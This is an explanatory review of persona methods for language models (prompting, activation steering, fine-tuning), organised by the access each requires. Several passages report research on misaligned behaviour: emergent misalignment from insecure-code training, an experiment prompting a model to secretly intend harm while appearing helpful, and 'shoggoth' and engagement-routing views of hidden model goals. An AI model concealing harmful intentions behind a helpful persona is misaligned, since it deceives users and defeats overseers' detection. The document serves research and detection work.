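# Giving a language model a persona: prompting, activation steering and training, and the access to the model each one needs

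## What a persona is, and what different kinds of access to a model allow

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Chat assistants built on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, also have something like a character: a tone, a set of habits, and things they will and will not do. Researchers call this a persona, though they have not agreed on what the word means. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) notes that the field uses "persona", "trait", "role" and "character" interchangeably. Its working definition is a behavioural disposition that comes with a description in ordinary language and a rubric for scoring replies. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona as whatever persists across the texts of one speaker, such as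 traits, values and style. Under this definition, someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona, because persona and situation together predict the behaviour. Both definitions fit a consistent pattern of behaviour that a short description can capture, such as "evil", "a patient tutor" or "a retired farmer who dislikes risk".

Persona alignment means making a model's behaviour match a chosen persona, by whatever method. The term covers two different goals. A company may want its assistant to have a consistent character, such as being candid and hard to flatter. A social scientist may want the model to answer a survey as a particular person or a whole population would. These goals need different measures of success, and *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) measures contrasts in the model's own behaviour separately from agreement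 with the distribution of human answers. For example, a model told to be cautious might turn down every gamble, which is a strong contrast, without resembling any cautious person.

*Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) is an example of the imitative kind. It compares models' answers with the human distribution of the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits. Making replies more random brought one open model, Qwen2.5-72B, somewhat closer to the human distribution (the distance fell from 1.43 to 1.09), but persona descriptions brought it much closer. Imitation also requires that a persona not change behaviour its description doesn't cover. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) tests this by giving a model a high or low taste for risk and then asking it to choose a sales region and the colour of a phone case. Only the choice of region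 should depend on the taste for risk.

### How a chat model comes to have a character

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of books, news articles, code and forum threads. The result is a base model, which continues any document it receives. Since people wrote most of those documents, predicting them well depends on modelling people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, for a job reference without knowing that David wants the job too. A plausible continuation has to fit what each of them wants and knows.

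A base model can act as a crude assistant if the user writes the opening of a transcript between a person and a helpful AI and has the model continue it. One early version of this method put fourteen sample conversations at the start of the transcript. The transcript makes a helpful reply the most likely continuation without changing the model's weights.

Post-training makes that behaviour the default. Developers train the model on dialogues, first with example replies and then usually with some form of reward for replies that people prefer or that follow a written set of principles. The result is the Assistant persona, the character a chat model shows when nobody has asked for another. Minder and colleagues describe it as the "nearest available interpolation of voices" from the pretraining data, lightly anchored by post-training.

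### Weights, activations and adapters

A model's weights are the numbers that training has set, about seven billion of them in a "7B" model. They stay the same from one conversation to the next. When a text comes in, the model turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second part, the MLP, which works on each token separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what was there, as Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, set out (leaving aside a normalisation step):

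h′ = h + attention(h)

h(next layer) = h′ + MLP(h′)

Engineers call this running total the residual stream. The numbers in it, like the other intermediate results, are called activations. They exist only while the model is processing a particular text. After the last layer, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure.

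Developers can introduce a persona at several points along this path. A prompt changes the input text. Activation steering leaves the text and weights unchanged and adds a vector v to the residual stream at a chosen layer, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. The vector is usually the difference between average activations with the trait and without it. Fine-tuning changes the weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest form, the trainer collects prompts with replies in the desired character and adjusts the weights to make each token of those replies more probable.

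Fine-tuning can train a small adapter instead of changing all of the model's weights. In the most common type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the trainer freezes a weight matrix W and learns two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter adds only 131,072. Anyone who has the adapter can remove it, or multiply BA by a factor to strengthen or weaken its effect.

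### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, have offered an account of how pretraining and post-training fit together. They claim no originality for the idea, which others had put forward since 2022, but their name for it has stuck. On this account pretraining gives the model a distribution over personas, a large stock of possible characters of which some are likelier than others. The stock includes rival guesses about the Assistant: perhaps it is helpful, perhaps rude, perhaps manipulative. Post-training examples then act as evidence. When a developer trains on a prompt x with a reply y, characters who would plausibly answer x with y gain weight and the rest lose it, much as in Bayes' rule:

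new weight of a persona ∝ old weight × probability that this persona answers x with y

The outcome is still a distribution, so the text of a conversation can keep shifting it. To predict what an assistant will do, Marks and colleagues recommend asking what the Assistant, as a character, would do. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical work, describes the Assistant on this view as a privileged persona among many that remain available.

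The account makes sense of some odd results. When researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, it also began to express a wish to harm people, an effect known as emergent misalignment. A model trained to use archaic names for birds said that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, training on the same code did not produce the wider misbehaviour. Marks and colleagues' explanation is that adding security flaws to someone's code is evidence of a malicious or subversive character when nobody asked for them, but only of obedience when someone did.

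This explanation may have been fitted to the result afterwards. In the LessWrong discussion of *the persona selection model*, one commenter argued that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as well. Most people who write insecure code mean well but were badly taught, the commenter said, so a model trained on such code should stay benign. A co-author of the post replied that the training examples insert vulnerabilities for no apparent reason, and that the theory could not have been used to explain the opposite result for the bird names. The commenter partly accepted the point about the bird names but not the one about the code.

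Suppose, with invented numbers, that malicious characters start with 1% of the weight and are ten times more likely than careless ones to write a given piece of code. Under the formula, three such examples raise their weight from 1% to about 91%. The result therefore depends much less on how rare malicious programmers are than on whether careless programmers write this kind of code nearly as often as malicious ones do. The two sides disagree on that second question because they read the dataset differently.

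The commenter wanted predictions made in advance, and some later tests come closer to that. If post-training selects among existing personas, base models should contain traces of them. Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for activation directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy at successive points in the pretraining of OLMo-3, an open 7B model. They found usable directions after 0.22% of pretraining, and these could still steer the finished chat model. Before the account appeared, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had mapped the activations of three open models playing 275 roles. The activations varied mainly along a line from fantastical characters to ones like consultants and reviewers, with the default Assistant almost at the consultant end. The base version of one of the models showed nearly the same structure, though it was reading replies that the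 chat version had written. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training moves a model to this region and only "loosely tethers" it there.

Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, devised a stranger test. Amram told a chat model that it secretly wished to harm the user but should act helpful and harmless, collected its answers to everyday dilemmas (too much change from a cashier, a lazy member of a group project) and filtered out anything suspicious. The base model then computed how probable each answer was after a header describing a secretly harmful assistant, and again after a neutral header. Amram summed the difference over 30 answers:

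Λ = Σ [log P(answer | harmful header) − log P(answer | neutral header)]

This sum separated the secretly harmful model's answers from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When asked directly which prompt had produced the answers, GPT-4.1 scored 0.48, and the chat model that had written them scored 0.36. The base model apparently associates a character's description with subtle habits of wording that a direct question does not reveal. Because the hidden characters in this experiment came from a prompt, the result supports the claim that base and chat models share a repertoire of personas more strongly than it supports the claim about how post-training determines the default one.

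Minder and colleagues added short first-person reflections, written to fit a list of values, to about 10% of the pretraining documents, and later fine-tuned the model so that its assistant spoke in the same voice. Models of 3 billion parameters trained on the reflections from the start followed the values better than models trained on them only near the end of pretraining, though the gain shrank when the fine-tuning data did not match the persona. These results fit the idea that post-training attaches the assistant to a character that already exists. It is unknown how well they carry over to models hundreds of times larger.

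Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour the account covers. They say that post-training can teach new skills, that the Assistant need not be one coherent character, and that treating fine-tuning as pure Bayesian conditioning is probably too strong. At one extreme, what they call the operating system view holds that the model is a neutral simulator and all goals belong to the characters it simulates. At the other, the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional tentacled monster, holds that the model has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. A router view falls between them, holding that post-training adds a simple mechanism for switching personas to suit some end, such as keeping users engaged.

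One of their own experiments shows how hard it is to choose. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user flips a coin to decide between a task the model favours and a repugnant one. The model continued the *user's* words with the side that led to the favoured task 88% of the time, and with the other side 1% of the time. Across many variants of the test, its base model produced the two sides about equally often. The Assistant's preferences had affected the user's text, which a strict operating system view does not predict. Another LessWrong commenter expects heavy reinforcement learning, which trains models on success at long tasks, to distort the Assistant until it resembles no character in the pretraining data. Marks and colleagues had seen no sign of this during 2025 but thought it plausible later.

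### How researchers score a persona

Nearly every result on personas depends on a second language model, called the judge, to grade the first model's replies. The judge receives a question, the reply and a rubric, and returns a trait score, commonly from 0 to 100. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) gives a typical rubric for compassion, in which 0–20 means dismissive or cold, 41–60 moderate, and 81–100 exceptional empathy. Izawa and colleagues use GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and average over the 20 most likely tokens for the score, weighting each by its probability, so if the probability is split between 60 and 80, the result falls in between. Lu and colleagues instead use a judge that labels replies as fully role-playing, somewhat role-playing or not role-playing at all.

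Coherence is scored separately because a model that rants in broken sentences may rate very high on "evil" and still be useless. The compassion study bases its coherence score only on fluency, logical structure, grammar and relevance. Izawa and colleagues also count hallucination against coherence, so a score of 80 may not mean the same thing in both papers. Ordinary benchmarks can't replace a coherence score, because they can miss incoherent text. In Izawa and colleagues' steering experiments, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, changed by no more than half a point for five of six personas, even at strengths where the text had become incoherent.

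*PERSONA* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.91 between its judge and three human experts, on 200 responses chosen to range from no sign of a trait to a strong display of it. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, found a much weaker correlation of 0.51 when 151 people and a panel of judges rated the everyday behaviour of 25 models. Agreement was probably lower because the default characters of commercial assistants differ only slightly, whereas a deliberately cruel reply is easy to tell from a kind one. The human raters in Contreras's study did not agree closely with one another either. Bias in the judges also explains some of the gap, since their ratings of verbosity had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, against 0.44 for people's ratings. Asking the models about themselves would be even less reliable,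 because their questionnaire answers had a correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of their behaviour.

One remedy is to repeat the grading with other judges. *Persona Dosing* (2026) did this for a comparison of two steering methods, using judge models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. All three judges rated the new method's text as more coherent, by 12 to 16 points, but none of their scores showed that it was clearly better at matching the requested strength of the trait. This supports some confidence in large differences in judge scores, but little in small differences between similar models.

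### Levels of access

How someone can change a model's persona depends on the access its owner gives them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and answers requests over the internet. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) describes the most powerful models as closed. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access for safety testers into black-box, grey-box and white-box. Its grey-box level groups together token probabilities, fine-tuning and a view of the activations, but these do such different things in work on personas that a finer scale is more useful here.

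With text-only access, a user sends text and gets text back. This is enough for every kind of prompting and for measuring the result, since a judge needs only the replies. A user can also roughly estimate probabilities by asking the same question many times. Contreras gave each model each questionnaire item 30 times and, where the true probabilities were available, found that the averages matched them almost exactly (a correlation of 0.999).

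Some services return token probabilities along with the text, but only 7 of Contreras's 25 models came with them. Providers have a reason to limit access, because outsiders can use the probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture, as Charnock and colleagues note. Token probabilities do not change a persona, but they help researchers measure it more precisely. Amram's method requires them for text that the user supplies. Repeated sampling would not help estimate these probabilities, since a model might never produce the same three-sentence answer twice.

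In hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads examples, and the provider trains the model and runs the result on its own machines. The customer gets a model with a new default character but no access to its weights. The provider decides which models and kinds of training to offer and what data to accept, and it can close the service, as OpenAI's withdrawal of fine-tuning shows. A provider may also sell fine-tuning without returning token probabilities, so a higher level of access does not always include the lower ones.

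Remote access to activations would let an outsider work on the model's internals while the weights stayed with the developer. Charnock and colleagues class observing activations as grey-box access and changing them as white-box access. Watching for a drift in persona therefore requires only grey-box access, but steering requires white-box access. Both are technically possible through an interface on the developer's servers. In the fullest version, which *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) calls "de facto white-box" access, an outsider can run arbitrary processes on a model without copying its parameters.

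Someone who has the weights can do all of this on their own hardware, without asking a provider. Most steering research is done this way. Izawa and colleagues worked on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and Lu and colleagues worked on open models of 27 to 70 billion parameters.

Whether a method trains the model is a separate question from whether its user must hold the weights. Activation steering trains nothing, but a customer who can only exchange text with a closed model cannot use it. The same customer can train the model if the provider sells hosted fine-tuning.

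| Method | Does it train the model? | Least access needed | Must the user hold the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a persona in a prompt, or giving examples there | No | Text only | No |
| Scoring a given text's likelihood under a persona description | No | Token probabilities for supplied text | No |
| Supervised fine-tuning on replies in character | Yes | Hosted fine-tuning | No |
| Monitoring a persona through activations | No | Remote reading of activations | No |
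| Activation steering | No | Remote changing of activations | Not in principle; in practice usually yes |
| Rescaling or combining trained adapters at will | Only to make the adapters | The weights | Yes |
| Writing a persona into the pretraining data | Yes | Control of the pretraining run | Yes, from the start |

Downloading a finished model is not enough for the last row. Minder and colleagues had to train their larger models from scratch on 500 billion tokens, so this approach is open only to developers and the few research groups that can pay for pretraining.

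## The case for prompting: a persona through text alone

Most people who give a model a persona describe it in words. Guides often recommend this, as *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) points out, but few researchers have studied it rigorously. The description usually goes in the system prompt, text that the developer places before the conversation and users normally do not see. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) writes a model's behaviour as π(y | x, c), the probability of a reply y given a question x and a system prompt c. Prompting changes only c, which can be enough to bring out a persona the default Assistant hardly ever shows.

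The case for using only a prompt is largely practical. A prompt needs only text access, so it works on the strongest closed models as well as on a small open one. It requires no training data or graphics cards, and a developer who dislikes the result can rewrite a sentence and try again within a minute. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for the researchers' own field, human–computer interaction, where few groups can afford to retrain a model. They ran the same persona prompts on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models, whereas a steering vector or an adapter fits only the model it came from.

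Defenders of prompting also expect persona prompts to work better as models get better at following instructions, because a persona prompt is an instruction.

### Six ways to write the prompt

Take a one-line persona, "You are a patient maths tutor." Each of the common techniques changes it in a different way.

| Technique | What the prompt becomes |
|---|---|
| Role instruction | You are a patient maths tutor. |
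| Graded adjectives | You are a maths tutor. You are extremely patient, very curious and a bit formal. |
| Example dialogues | You are a patient maths tutor. When a student wrote "I give up", you answered, "Which was the last line that made sense?" When a student asked for the solution, you answered, "What have you tried so far?" |
| Backstory | I failed algebra twice before a neighbour sat down with me every Thursday until I understood it. I have taught evening classes for nineteen years. (Then: answer as this person would.) |
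| Repeated reminder | You are a patient maths tutor. (Ten messages later: remember that you are a patient maths tutor, and write your next reply as one.) |
| Automatic search | You are a maths tutor. Ask one short question at a time, and do not give a solution until the student has attempted a step. |

A role instruction can be a bare label or a long description. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, wrote each persona in three lengths, at about 5, 75 and 150 tokens. The shortest mathematician persona is only a job title, while the longest also has a list of subjects and a warning about sign errors. The position of the text can matter too. Llama-3.1-8B, a model heavily tuned to follow system prompts, gained more and lost less when the persona was in the system prompt than in the user's message. The position made little difference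 for Qwen and Mixtral models.

A prompt can also use graded adjectives to set how strongly a model expresses a trait. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) expanded the psychologist Lewis Goldberg's list of bipolar adjectives to 104 adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative" for low and high extraversion. They added qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely" to give nine levels for each Big Five trait. The models then answered a 300-item personality questionnaire. In 11 of the 12 models tested this way, the requested level and the resulting score had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80.

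These results are also the best support for the forecast. The questionnaire is scored from 1 to 5, so a prompt could move a trait by at most 4 points between its lowest and highest settings. Prompts moved traits by an average of 0.78 points in Mistral 7B Instruct and at least 3 points in GPT-4o and models with more than 62 billion active parameters, including 3.67 points in Flan-PaLM 540B. Base models, which have no instruction tuning, gave answers too inconsistent to measure. Control weakened in every model when the prompt set all five traits at once. In the small Flan-PaLM 8B, the range for agreeableness shrank from 1.75 points to 0.64, but in the two best models prompts still moved each trait by at least 2.5 points on average.

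A model might answer a questionnaire in character but still write as it always does. Serapio-García and colleagues therefore had four of the models write social media posts under the same prompts and rated the posts with software that estimates personality from text. The average rank correlation between requested and rated levels ranged from 0.68 to 0.82 across the models. Questionnaire scores also correlated with the ratings of the posts (0.67). This link was far weaker in Contreras's study, which compared models' default characters rather than prompted extremes.

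A prompt can use example dialogues to demonstrate a trait instead of describing it. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) lists such demonstrations alongside role descriptions and retrieved memories, which are notes that software looks up and pastes into the prompt. Demonstrations work like the sample conversations that turn a base model into a crude assistant, and they can specify details that an adjective doesn't, such as how much help a patient tutor gives before asking a question. However, the model has to process them with every request and may copy incidental features, such as their length.

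A backstory is less direct, because the model has to infer the trait from details of a person's life. Serapio-García and colleagues used fifty short first-person descriptions, including one of a blogger who keeps a salt-water aquarium and is allergic to peanuts. They used the descriptions to get varied answers from each model and did not target a particular trait. Backstories are well suited to simulating survey respondents, where a whole person matters more than one strong trait.

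Reminders mention the persona again just before the model replies. Leins and colleagues tested one that repeated the whole persona and another that began "Remember your persona specified in the system prompt" and asked the model to continue in a way that reflected the persona. Their software inserted the reminder for a single reply and then deleted it, so the other party to the conversation never saw it.

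A program can also write the prompt. Hu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 three tasks, each with a description of the ideal expert for it, and had it write the description for a new task. This produces a single draft, whereas in an automatic search a model writes several candidates, a judge scores the replies each one produces, and the program keeps the best, asks for variations on them and repeats the process. The winning prompt will reflect the judge's preferences, including its biases. Hu and colleagues dealt with one such bias, a preference for whichever answer comes first, by running every comparison in both orders and counting a win only if the same answer won both times.

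### Expert personas and accuracy

People often add a persona to get better work, expecting a model told it is an expert to answer like one. Hu and colleagues tested this on six open models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Eight of their twelve personas were experts, such as a software engineer or a humanities scholar, and four described a way of behaving, such as a safety monitor. They measured the quality of written answers with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that a judge model scores out of 10. They measured knowledge with MMLU and safety with three collections of harmful requests.

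Expert personas raised MT-Bench scores in five of eight categories, by as much as 0.65 for extracting information from text, and lowered them in mathematics, humanities and coding, where the loss was also 0.65. The safety monitor persona raised refusals on JailbreakBench, a collection of prompts designed to get round safety training, from 53.2% to 70.9%, or 14 more refusals across 79 prompts. The shortest version of that persona added only 8.9 points. On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with the shortest personas and to 66.3% with the longest, so longer descriptions increased both the gain in refusals and the loss in accuracy.

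Hu and colleagues attribute the split to the two stages of training. Models learn facts mostly in pretraining. They learn tone, format and refusal mostly in post-training, from examples that look much like a persona prompt, so a persona strengthens those behaviours. Hu and colleagues suggest, more tentatively, that a persona also puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recall of facts.

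The same reasoning explains why personas both help and harm models more when those models are tuned harder for system prompts. Such a model has learned to give great weight to the system prompt, whether or not it suits the question. Mistral-7B, which has no default system prompt, lost 1.4 points on MMLU with personas matched to the subject, and its average refusal rate on harmful requests rose by 1.9 points. Llama-3.1-8B lost 22.1 points on MMLU, and its refusal rate rose by 9.1 points.

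The test's scoring method may explain part of Llama's loss. Under a persona that only described a helpful assistant, its accuracy on social science questions fell to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The same persona lowered its accuracy on MMLU's miscellaneous subjects by only about 6 points. The scoring compares the probabilities of the letters A to D, so a prompt that makes the model favour one letter could ruin the score without affecting the knowledge stored in the model. However, Llama also lost about 14 points in both science and humanities, where Qwen2.5-7B lost nothing with matched experts. The MT-Bench results do not fit the pattern, since Mistral, the model least tuned for system prompts, dropped from 8.74 to 7.16. There is good evidence that personas can damage accuracy, but the evidence linking this to system-prompt tuning comes from only a few small models.

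Two of the six models lost their safety training when they were trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. They refused almost no harmful requests under any persona. A prompt can strengthen a behaviour the model already has, but here it could not restore the refusals that this training had removed.

Someone who relies on prompts can respond to the lost accuracy by leaving the persona out when a question is factual. Hu and colleagues build this choice into a trained adapter that can be switched on and off, which requires access to the model's weights. A separate model that sorts incoming questions could make a similar choice through text alone, though they object that this makes every request more expensive.

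### Role-play requests from real users

Benchmark questions don't reflect the way people use personas well. A typical request is closer to "review this plan as an experienced investor", where the role also indicates what a good answer should contain. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, collected requests of this kind from two public logs of chatbot conversations. They rewrote each request in two versions that differed only in whether they included the role, and dropped tasks that made no sense without it. They gave both versions the same one to three constraints that a program can check, such as an exact number of sentences or a ban on commas. A simulated user then continued each conversation for up to five exchanges.

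A judge model scored the replies against checklists written from the version without the role, so a reply got no credit for merely sounding like a cardiologist. The table shows how the persona changed each of eight models' scores. Changes in the first two measures are percentages of the five-point scale. For the third measure, the table gives the change in the percentage of prompts whose constraints the model fully met.

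| Model | Expert depth | Complete, usable procedure | Strict instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | +19.8 | +13.7 | −24.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +18.5 | +12.5 | −27.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | +19.6 | +12.5 | −27.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +16.1 | −28.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +1.0 | +3.8 | −30.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +3.9 | −29.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +10.2 | −20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −17.0 |

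In one task, a user wanted Python code to detect and prevent sepsis in patients with brain and spinal cord injuries. Without a role, the model described a standard prediction pipeline. With the words "as a data scientist" added, it dealt with the scarcity of septic patients in the data and warned that the usual treatment, large amounts of fluid, can make the brain swell. The answer's depth score rose from 1.0 to 4.2.

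Some of the average gain comes from length, because models write more when they have a role. In the Qwen family, the improvement in depth fell from 0.97 to 0.46 of a point when Ji and colleagues compared only replies of similar length. The measured gain also depends on the judge. On one set of 200 pairs, the gain in depth was 0.35 with the Qwen judge and only 0.05 with Claude Opus 4.8. Results for the procedures were much closer across all four judges, with gains of 0.49 to 0.63. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is an exception to the whole pattern, and Ji and colleagues do not explain why.

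The evidence for the loss in strict instruction following is stronger, because a program checked the replies and adjusting for length made no difference. Models still got outer features such as titles mostly right, but they failed more often on constraints that apply throughout the text, such as forbidden words and word limits. Ji and colleagues think that writing like an expert, with full explanations, conflicts with these limits. This is consistent with the better formatting that Hu and colleagues found, because a judge can rate a reply's layout highly even if it has nine sentences instead of the required eight.

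This result also counts against the forecast that prompting will improve as models get better at following instructions. Between the 4B and the 397B Qwen models, strict accuracy rose from 76.9% to 84.5% without a persona, but only from 52.4% to 55.6% with one. Larger models may play a role better, as Serapio-García and colleagues found, without getting much better at obeying a word limit while playing it.

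The third effect was an increase in unsupported details, such as statistics, institutions or studies with no basis in the conversation. Ji and colleagues examined 321 cases from the largest Qwen model and found that a third were statistics and a quarter were named people, places or organisations. Average scores for avoiding such details changed little, from a fall of 2.5 points to a rise of 0.9, and in the Qwen family the change disappeared after adjustment for length. A persona apparently adds unsupported details mainly by making the model write more. Nobody checked the details against outside sources, so some may be true.

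### Can a prompt control intensity and last through a conversation?

The first of two main complaints about prompting is that words give poor control over how strong a trait is. *SAC* (2025) says that most existing methods have no way to control this, and proposes one for sixteen traits that anchors each level to adjectives. *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (2025) states the intensity of each Big Five trait in the prompt. Serapio-García and colleagues used nine levels, and showed that a large model can put such requests in the right order. But nothing guarantees that the step from "a bit" to "very" is the same size for two traits or in two models, so a correct order doesn't make the levels a calibrated scale. *Persona Dosing* aims for that precision by steering activations towards a requested score.

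The second complaint is that prompted personas fade. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. They cut the conversations off at ten points and asked the same test questions each time. Knowledge of the character, style and consistency all declined, and they declined faster when the user asked for recipes and travel plans than when the user interviewed the character. The models drifted back towards their default behaviour. For example, when asked early on about the most painful way to kill someone, Gemma 3 27B playing Lestat talked about pressure points, but after 102 rounds it refused to answer.

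Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the decline occurs because the growing text dilutes the influence of the persona description. Every conversation fitted well within the model's limit, so running out of room does not explain it. The persona faded less in larger models, but it faded in all of them, including the closed Gemini 2.5 Flash. Conversations as long as 100 rounds are rare, making up less than 0.01% of one large public log. But a much shorter tutoring session can still suffer if the tutor slips from asking questions into giving answers.

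Defenders of prompting reply that a developer can repeat or rewrite the prompt as the conversation goes on. Leins and colleagues tested this in 1,200 conversations, in which a model played a student with high or moderate ADHD symptoms telling a friend about the school day. The two exchanged 28 messages in total. After every four messages, four judge models rated 18 symptoms, giving a total score between 0 and 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

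Repeating the full persona slowed the decline by 35 to 38%, and the short reminder slowed it by 22 to 27%. Intervening only after the scores had drifted worked no better overall than intervening on a fixed schedule. Each repetition had only a brief effect. Scores rose by 0.8 points on average across intervals that included a repetition of the persona and fell by 5.2 across the others, although the second figure includes the steep early decline before any reminder. The short reminder had no significant effect on the moderate persona, which needed the full text.

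Rewriting the prompt did far better. A separate monitor model received the persona, the last four messages and a table comparing each symptom's current rating with its rating at the start. It wrote two to four sentences telling the student model what to show more or less of in its next reply. This cut the rate of decline by 87% after the second measurement, when the corrections could begin to work. Over the whole conversation, the average still fell from 26.6 to 18.9, a loss about 60% smaller than without intervention.

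Unlike the other methods, the monitor also received the symptom-by-symptom ratings that the experimenters used to measure success, so its instructions could target those ratings directly. A fairer test would have new judges rate the student on a different scale. There was also no human comparison, and a real student might show fewer symptoms too once the conversation had moved on from the day's troubles. Still, the procedure needs only text access, and it worked on a mix of open and closed models. It requires extra model calls every few messages, which removes some of the simplicity that made prompting attractive.

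## The case for steering activations: a persona as a direction inside the model

A prompt changes a model's character only through the activations the model computes from it. Activation steering changes those activations directly. Its supporters hold that a trait such as sycophancy corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction in activation space. Moving the activations along this direction makes the replies more flattering, and moving them the opposite way makes the replies less so.

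The basic method requires no training run. The strength of the trait is set with a number such as 0.7 or 1.3 instead of a word such as "very". Software adds the vector at every token, so the effect does not depend on a description in the prompt that gets further away as the conversation grows. The same direction can also be used to measure the trait, because a reply's activations tend to lie further along it when the reply shows more of the trait.

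A customer who can only exchange text with a model cannot do any of this, because they cannot read or change its activations. For this reason, Lu and colleagues chose open-weight models. None of the three they used was a frontier model.

### Computing a steering vector

The usual recipe, difference-in-means, compares replies that show the trait with replies that don't. For each reply, the researcher takes the residual-stream vector h at one layer and averages it over all the tokens of the reply. The steering vector is then

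v = (mean of h over replies with the trait) − (mean of h over replies without it)

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a model answers two questions, first under a prompt that asks for warmth and then under one that asks for coldness, with these invented activations:

| | Warm reply | Cold reply |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | (3, 1, 4) | (1, 2, 2) |
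| Question 2 | (5, 1, 2) | (3, 2, 0) |
| Mean | (4, 1, 3) | (2, 2, 1) |

The steering vector is (4, 1, 3) − (2, 2, 1) = (2, −1, 2). Moving from the first question to the second shifts the warm and cold activations by the same amount, (2, 0, −2), so the subtraction removes the effect of the topic. This is why researchers ask the same questions in both the warm and cold cases.

Later, the model is answering an ordinary request that does not mention warmth, and its activation at this layer is h = (1, 3, 1). Steering replaces it with

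h′ = h + αv

With α = 1, h′ is (3, 2, 3). With α = 0.5, the change is smaller and h′ is (2, 2.5, 2). With α = −1, h′ is (−1, 4, −1), which should make the reply colder. The remaining layers continue from the changed vector, and the software repeats the addition at the next token.

The dot product of h with the vector, divided by the vector's length of 3, gives a measure of the reply's warmth. The unsteered activation scores (2×1 − 1×3 + 2×1)/3 = 0.33. The warm replies average 4.33 and the cold ones 1.33, so the new reply looks even colder than the average cold example. Steering with α = 1 raises its score to 3.33.

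Runjin Chen and colleagues turned this recipe into an automatic pipeline in 2025 and called the results persona vectors. A strong language model receives a description of a trait and writes five pairs of opposing system prompts, forty questions that should bring the trait out, and a rubric for the judge. Half the questions are used to compute the vector and the rest to test it. Several later papers re-ran the pipeline. Izawa and colleagues used 200 replies, one for each combination of ten prompts and twenty questions. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, sampled ten times as many and discarded replies that were incoherent or did not show what the prompt had asked for.

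The researcher also has to choose a layer, usually by trying several. For most traits, the best layer was 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and 16 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. This search takes most of the compute. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, estimate that an exhaustive sweep of layers and strengths takes about 10 GPU-hours per trait, though using the vector afterwards adds almost no compute.

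The recipe gets its examples by prompting, so it can fail where prompting fails. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b refused to answer whenever the system prompt contained the word "evil", which left Zeng and colleagues with no evil replies to average. They had to take a vector from a fine-tuned variant of the model instead.

### Which traits respond

*PERSONA* applied the recipe to both ends of each Big Five trait in Qwen2.5-7B. The judge's trait scores for five of the ten vectors show how unevenly they work:

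| Trait | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Solitary | 9.2 | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 |
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

The outgoing vector raises the score at each step, as supporters of steering promise. The calm vector can't raise a score that is already 96, but it can lower it. The self-interest score hardly changes, which *PERSONA* attributes to safety training. The effect of a step also varies by trait. Going from α = 1 to α = 2 adds 51 points of nervousness but only 13 points of outgoingness.

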